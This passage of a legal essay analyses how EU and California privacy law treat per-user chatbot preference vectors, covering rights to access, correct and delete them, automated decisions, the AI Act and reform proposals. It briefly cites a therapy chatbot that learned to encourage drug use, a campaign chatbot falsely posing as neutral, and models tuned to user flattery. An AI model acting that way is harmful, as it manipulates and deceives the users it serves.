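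The first change resembles *SRB*, but the second departs from it. Under *SRB*, if the research partner passes nameless vectors to an advertising company that can match them to people, the vectors are personal data for that transfer. Under the Commission's text, the partner could have argued that they were not. The proposal would not have affected a vector stored under a user's account, because the chatbot company knows whose it is.

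The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the law firm Legance (2026), they concluded that it contradicted settled case law and would materially narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to its form, arguing in a passage quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". The Commission also wanted the power to decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, which the two bodies argued against because that power would affect the scope of the law itself.

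Many national governments agreed with them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026) set out changes to the Commission's proposal for governments to discuss. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymisation in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

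The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany objected, among other things, that no impact assessment had been done beforehand.

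Even with the definition unchanged, the EDPB would give technical and legal guidance under the Council's plan so that organisations apply pseudonymisation consistently. A March draft, reproduced with Germany's comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), went further and envisaged guidelines with criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities". Such guidelines could matter more to a company that shares user vectors than the wording of the definition.

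The European Parliament has an equal say and could still reopen the question. It has yet to adopt its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. For its *Ranking* (2026), noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes the package, examined more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament and found that some from the centre-right European People's Party would limit the law's scope. As of December 2026, the original definition still applies, as the Court interpreted it in *Nowak* and *SRB*.

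### California's definition

California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closer than European law to describing preference models explicitly. It counts as personal information any inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions or attitudes. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that this includes inferences a business generates internally. A user vector computed from clicks fits this description well. The Act also covers information linked to a household, so a vector fitted to a family's shared account is easier to classify than it is in Europe.

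Removing names isn't enough to take data outside the Act. A business can treat data as "deidentified" only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to them. The business must also publicly commit not to re-identify the data and bind recipients by contract. A company that sent vectors without names to a partner, but hadn't made these commitments, would still be sharing personal information.

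AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, makes clear that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A language model that could repeat a user's prompt about Parkinson's disease would qualify. It is less clear whether the amendment covers a model that never repeats anyone's words but whose probabilities show that a comparison was in its training data. The EDPB's test deals with this case more directly because it covers extraction from inside a model as well as answers to questions.

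The biggest difference is that California leaves political opinions off its list of sensitive information, which gets extra protection and includes data that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership or health. A vector that reveals only how a user votes would therefore be ordinary personal information in California, although one that reveals the user's religion could count as sensitive.

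## Duties, individual rights and proposed rules

Suppose Katrin, a student in Vienna, supports abortion rights but spends three weeks using a chatbot to practise the opposite case for a debate. The company that runs the chatbot has fitted eight weights to her choices. One weight applies to a base reward function that scores how strongly an answer defends tradition, and it has risen to 1.2. If two answers differ by one point on that function and are otherwise equal, the model now predicts a 77 per cent chance that she will pick the more traditional one.

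The company stores the vector under Katrin's account, so it is personal data, and the GDPR lets her ask the company to show, correct or delete it. The company normally has a month to respond. These rights work well for an address or a medical note, which anyone can read, but less well for eight numbers that can't be interpreted without the shared model.

### Seeing the vector

European guidelines extend Katrin's right of access beyond what she typed to data that a company has observed or derived about her, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The company should therefore send her the prompts, her choices and the eight weights. It must also tell her why it uses them, how long it plans to keep them and who has received them. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people can normally demand the recipients' actual names, so Katrin could find out whether they include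 a research partner or an advertiser.

It is less clear how far Katrin's other rights apply to the weights. *Tell me something new* points out that most rights in the GDPR concern data people have supplied and already know, while an inferred profile often contains information they don't know, including how a company views them. Katrin can't dispute a weight she doesn't know about, so access is especially important for inferred data.

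She would learn very little from a list of eight decimals. The CJEU has held that a copy of someone's data must be intelligible, but sending her the base reward functions might expose trade secrets, and she would need software to run them. A short list of predictions would be more useful, and could include pairs of answers with the probability that she would pick each one, such as the 77 per cent for the answer against abortion. No court seems to have decided whether a company must provide this.

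### Correcting an inferred value

The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but a weight of 1.2 is neither accurate nor inaccurate by itself, because its meaning depends on the function it applies to. Katrin would do better to dispute the model's predictions about her than the weight.

Some mistakes are easy to fix. If Katrin's brother made some of the choices on her account, the company should remove them and refit the weights. In *Nowak*, the case about the accountancy exam, the CJEU gave a similar example, an exam script mixed up with another candidate's. It also held that candidates can't use the right to rectification to change wrong answers, because the script accurately records what they wrote.

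The debate practice is a harder case because Katrin did make those choices. Whether data is accurate depends on what a company uses it for. The weight of 1.2 may accurately predict what she will click on while preparing for the debate, but it is a bad record of her views on abortion. If the company used it to choose an answer to her medical question, she would have a strong argument that it was inaccurate for that purpose.

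The company could refit the weights without the choices from those three weeks if it still has her other comparisons. If the tradition weight fell to 0.1, the predicted chance of her picking the traditional answer would drop from 77 to 52 per cent. Without the other comparisons, an engineer would have to change the tradition weight by hand, and a related weight, such as one on formality, might still reflect some of the old inference.

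People can also add a statement to incomplete data. European regulators give the example of a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a high-risk group for heart disease. The classification can be statistically correct even if the patient never falls ill, but the patient can add evidence from a more advanced system. A note that Katrin was practising for a debate would help a person reading her file. But the program that ranks her answers uses only the eight numbers, so the note would not affect the ranking unless somebody adjusted the weights to reflect it.

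Sometimes the model predicts a person's choices accurately, but the person dislikes what it has learned. Katrin's choices might show that she enjoys flattery, although she wishes she didn't. She could reasonably ask the company to reduce the weight the model gives to flattery, but this would not correct a factual error. It would make the model follow the preferences she wishes she had. The company could offer a setting for this, but the right to rectification probably doesn't require one.

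If Katrin disputes the accuracy of a weight, she can require the company to keep the vector in storage but stop using it while the company checks the weight. This is useful because it takes effect before anyone has settled what the weight means.

### Moving, objecting and deleting

The right to portability lets people take their data to another service in a format that software can read. European regulators interpret it as covering data that people provide and data that a company observes as they use its service, but not data that the company infers. Katrin could therefore take her prompts and clicks, but not the model weights that the company inferred from them.

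A user who switches companies loses little by leaving her weights behind. The corresponding function in the new company's system might track humour, and then a weight of 1.2 would get her more jokes. Her choices are more useful, because the new company can fit its own weights to them. But it can't interpret a click without the two answers she chose between. The old company's chatbot wrote those answers, so the old company might argue that she didn't provide them. The exported file would also show her choices about abortion in plain text, so a leak of the file would be more dangerous than a leak of the vector.

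The company's justification under the GDPR for using the data, called its legal basis, affects which rights she has. Portability applies only if the company relies on her consent or a contract with her. If it relies on its "legitimate interests", she can object to the profiling on grounds relating to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it proves it has compelling reasons that override her interests. If it uses the vector for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason, and it must stop.

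Katrin can demand deletion if she withdraws the consent on which the company relied, if her objection succeeds or if the company no longer needs the data. The company should delete the comparisons as well as the weights, because it could otherwise recompute the weights from them. It must also tell anyone who received the vector about the deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Katrin should ask for a copy before demanding deletion, because she may otherwise have no way to show what the company had inferred.

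Deleting Katrin's data from the shared base functions is much harder, and she has no right to deletion if those functions are anonymous. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) called it "unclear" how users could enforce their right to be forgotten against a large language model. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models accepts that an authority can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully, but Katrin can't demand this herself.

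### What the company must do without being asked

A company needs a legal basis before it starts training a preference model on a user's data. A contract with the user is a weak basis if personalisation is an optional extra. European regulators give the example of an online shop, which needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel but doesn't need a profile of the customer's tastes, even if the contract's small print mentions one. A chatbot company would have a better argument if it sold personalised answers as the service itself. If it relies on legitimate interests instead, it has to weigh them against the user's interests, and a detailed profile that covers much of a person's life is harder to justify than a record that the user prefers short answers.

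If the vector counts as special category data, the company can't rely on legitimate interests alone. In practice, it would need explicit consent, meaning a clear statement of agreement to a specific use. Consent must also be informed, but nobody has tested how well per-user reward functions reveal politics or religion. The company would therefore have to tell users that the system may learn to predict their political opinions, with unknown accuracy. Some users would refuse, and the company would have to offer them a version without the vector.

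Purpose limitation restricts what the company can do with the vector later. Unless the company has consent or a law permits the new use, the new purpose must be compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, what users would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, the consequences of the new use and the safeguards that apply. Regulators say new consent may be needed if an app that uses people's location to find nearby restaurants also uses it to show them pizza ads because they get home late. Selling users' employers a measure of how much those users defer to authority would be much more clearly incompatible.

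Data minimisation means that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs. In *Schrems* (2024), the CJEU held that a social network can't use all the personal data it has gathered to target advertising without limits on time or type of data. For a preference model, minimisation favours deleting old comparisons and keeping the short vector, but the company needs those comparisons to refit the weights, correct mistakes and explain its predictions. It could keep them for a fixed period, such as six months, and let users choose to keep them longer.

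A company that profiles people on a large scale using sensitive data must also assess the risks before it starts. That assessment is the natural place for the missing test of whether user vectors reveal politics, although the company would need to know some users' politics to run it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that amendments to the EU's AI Act have provided a legal basis for using special category data to detect bias since 27 July 2026. That could help a company check whether its chatbot gives conservatives worse answers. The legal basis less clearly covers testing whether the vectors reveal which users are conservative, because that concerns privacy rather than bias.

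Data protection by design requires the company to build in safeguards from the start, taking their cost into account. The default settings must also limit the data to what each purpose requires. If the purpose is to get the length and tone of answers right, the company could exclude choices about abortion or elections from the fitting program unless the user opts in. Some clues to the user's politics would remain, but accuracy on tone would fall only slightly.

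The EU may loosen some of these duties. White reports that the Council's October 2026 negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus would allow AI models to be trained on sensitive data, subject to new safeguards, and would clarify the legal grounds for training on personal data. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that critics call this a blanket permission and that the camps in the European Parliament are still far apart. As of December 2026, none of this is law, so the existing duties apply.

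### When a prediction counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU (2023) confirmed that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

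SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. But a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither party could be made to explain the score, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

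The same reasoning would apply if a chatbot company sold employers a score for deference to authority. If employers rejected nearly everyone with a low score, the chatbot company would be making a decision under Article 22 each time it calculated a score. Having a recruiter merely approve the results wouldn't change this, because regulators require a person with the authority and competence to reach a different conclusion. If the score revealed political opinions, the company would need explicit consent or a law that served a substantial public interest to justify the decision, and a contract wouldn't be enough.

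Choosing a blunt answer over a polite one is also automatic, but it rarely affects anyone significantly. Most targeted ads don't have a significant effect either, although regulators make exceptions, such as repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty. A chatbot that slanted its medical advice to suit a user's supposed religion might also affect that user significantly. The search for strike sympathisers could have much worse consequences, but the GDPR doesn't cover national security, and a separate EU directive governs how the police use personal data.

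The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

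An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The agency might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

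If an employer rejected Katrin because of her vector, the equation r_u = λ_u · φ would therefore not be an adequate explanation. It would be better to tell her that she would have scored above the cut-off without the choices she made in the three weeks before her debate. The company could work this out only if it had kept those choices, so strict data minimisation can make a good explanation impossible. The company also couldn't refuse to explain just by calling the base functions a trade secret. It would have to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much Katrin could see.

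This right to an explanation is firmly established only for decisions under Article 22. Katrin could use it to challenge the rejected job application, but probably not to find out why the chatbot answered her question about abortion as it did. For most personalisation, she would have to rely on her general right to an intelligible copy of her data.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have significantly changed the EU's approach to automated decisions, according to the law firm Steptoe. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later Council draft dropped the plan to weaken Article 22. The EU has not adopted any change, so both judgments still apply.

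### Limits on advertising and manipulation

Other European laws prohibit particular uses of a profile, whatever the company's legal basis. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has banned online platforms, except those run by small businesses, from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for people who consent.

The ban may not cover ads in chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request, which describes Facebook but not a private conversation with an AI system. If a social network used vectors from its own chatbot to choose ads for its public feed, the ban could apply. The network might argue that the vectors only predict preferences and that it never labelled anyone's politics, which raises the unresolved question of when a vector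 counts as special category data.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It allows a campaign to use personal data to target political ads online only if the data came from the person, the person gave separate and explicit consent to its use for political advertising, and the targeting doesn't involve profiling with special category data. The undisclosed campaign chatbot that argued for the care-home tax would probably break these rules if its messages counted as political advertising. It used a value, duty to family, to choose its argument. Special category data includes philosophical beliefs, but it is unclear whether a sense of family duty counts as a philosophical belief.

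Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect, citing the difficulty of complying. Their withdrawal doesn't prevent a campaign from running its own chatbot.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, also applies outside advertising. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

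A chatbot that posed as neutral to win votes for a tax would be deceptive, but it is hard to call a vote for a tax significant harm. It would also be hard to prove that the deception changed any particular person's vote, since tailoring added only about half a point on a 100-point scale in the largest experiment. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use is a clearer case of harm. The company could argue that the manipulation wasn't purposeful because it was a by-product of training, although the ban covers effects as well as aims.

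The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from measurements of a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face or way of walking. A company that inferred a user's politics from a photograph could therefore break the ban, but one that inferred them from user vectors or the answers the user preferred would not. The Commission's 2025 guidelines draw a similar line for systems that infer emotions, treating analysis of how someone types as biometric but not analysis of what they wrote.

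The AI Act's ban on social scoring might be more relevant to the strike example. It applies when someone evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or predicted personality, and the resulting score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting. The ban could plausibly cover a city that denied housing to people whose chatbot choices suggested a dislike of authority. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

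### California's rules and orders to delete models

Someone in Los Angeles with the same vector as Katrin would have different rights. California's privacy law lets people see the inferences a business has drawn about them and ask it to correct inaccurate information. But its right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. A company could argue that it must delete the clicks but may keep the weights, because it produced the weights itself. The vector would then remain after the user's chats were deleted.

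California has also adopted rules on automated decisions, and businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending or health care. Neither advertising nor the choice between two chatbot answers counts as a significant decision. Businesses must notify people beforehand, and people can ask how the technology produced a decision about them. They can also opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer. Unlike California, Europe prohibits these automated decisions unless an exception applies.

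The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than either system by ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos, over allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. The FTC has ordered similar deletions from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

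The closest case to a preference model involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data, including likes, under false pretences and used it to predict people's personalities. The FTC's 2019 order required the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. If a chatbot company trained its base reward functions on choices it had promised to delete, the FTC could seek a similar order. Deleting those functions would make every user's weights useless, so the company would not have to remove each person's influence separately.

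These orders bind only the company involved, and a user can't demand one. They also tend to come years after the company began using the model. Deleting the base functions would take personalisation away from every user, including those who never objected, so a regulator is likely to order it only for serious violations. There is no public record of an order against a per-user reward function.

### Proposals for new rules

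Existing law offers little protection against sensitive ads in private chats, and Katrin may have no right to learn why a chatbot chose an answer for her. The main reform proposals deal with different harms.

In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, at the University of Oxford, proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before drawing a high-risk inference about someone, a company would have to explain why the data was an acceptable basis for it, why it was relevant to the company's purpose and whether the method was reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating companies that hold a lot of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty similar to those of doctors and lawyers.

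A ban on secondary use would prevent a company from using a vector for anything except personalising answers, even if the user consented. Other proposals would give users control of their own profiles. Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project, for example, lets people keep their data in personal stores and decide which services can read it. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules for what a personalised chatbot may say.

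| Proposal | Main harm it addresses | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | Decisions based on unreliable or irrelevant predictions | Testing and justifying each high-risk inference | Testing may require people's real opinions or beliefs |
| Fiduciary duties | Use of a profile against the person it describes | Lost advertising income and more lawsuits | Loyalty to users conflicts with duties to shareholders |
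| Ban on secondary use | Surveillance and advertising | Lost income and some useful research | Outsiders can't easily detect violations |
| User-held profiles | Theft, mass searches and difficulty switching services | A common format, and more work for users | Companies can learn the preferences again from behaviour |
| Three-tier framework | Dangerous or divisive answers | Separate rules for countries and products | It doesn't limit what a company records |

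A right to reasonable inferences would help Katrin most. The company would have to justify treating her debate practice as evidence of her views, and the poor reliability of weights fitted to short histories would weaken its case. The right would do less for users whose vectors predicted their politics but where nobody had stated the prediction, because the company could deny having drawn an inference.

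Fiduciary duties would apply even if nobody had drawn an inference. A company that used a customer's liking for reassurance to sell them a loan would be disloyal, whatever the vector's legal status. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from this kind of behaviour. It is also unclear what loyalty requires when a user enjoys flattery but says they value honesty. A doctor would usually put the patient's interests ahead of what the patient likes to hear, but many people wouldn't want a chatbot company to decide what is good for them.

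A ban on secondary use is the most direct remedy for the search for strike sympathisers. It would forbid the search whether or not the vectors reveal politics, so nobody would have to prove that they do. A government could still override the ban by law, and a company could secretly break it. A short deadline for deletion would help with both problems, because nobody can search deleted vectors. The inconvenience to users would be small, since the system would only have to relearn their preferences after a long absence.

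User-held profiles would also make mass searches harder, but companies could pressure people into sharing their profiles by offering worse service to those who refused. Profiles would be technically hard to move between companies, because a user's weights work only with one set of base reward functions. A portable profile would need either a shared set of functions or a readable history of the user's choices. Companies have little reason to agree on shared functions, and a readable history is more sensitive than the weights.

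The three-tier framework from Kirk and colleagues starts with restrictions that nobody can remove, such as those on terrorist content or threats of violence. The language model's provider must implement them. In the second tier, the provider or a company that builds an application with the model can add its own restrictions and requirements. Users then set their preferences within those limits. For example, someone could ask for a rude or sarcastic chatbot but not a racist one.

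A second-tier rule could require a chatbot to present several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether cannabis should be legal. Katrin would then see arguments for abortion rights even with a tradition weight of 1.2, and her next choices could correct the model's mistake. The framework limits only the chatbot's answers, so the weight would stay on record. A company could add another second-tier rule that a user's choices on contentious questions never change their weights.

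Someone would still have to decide which questions are contentious. The framework gives most of that power to the companies that provide the models, because their restrictions bind every application and user below them. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "both an opportunity and a threat". A single provider could protect millions of people from political profiling by changing one rule, and could remove that protection just as easily unless the law required it.
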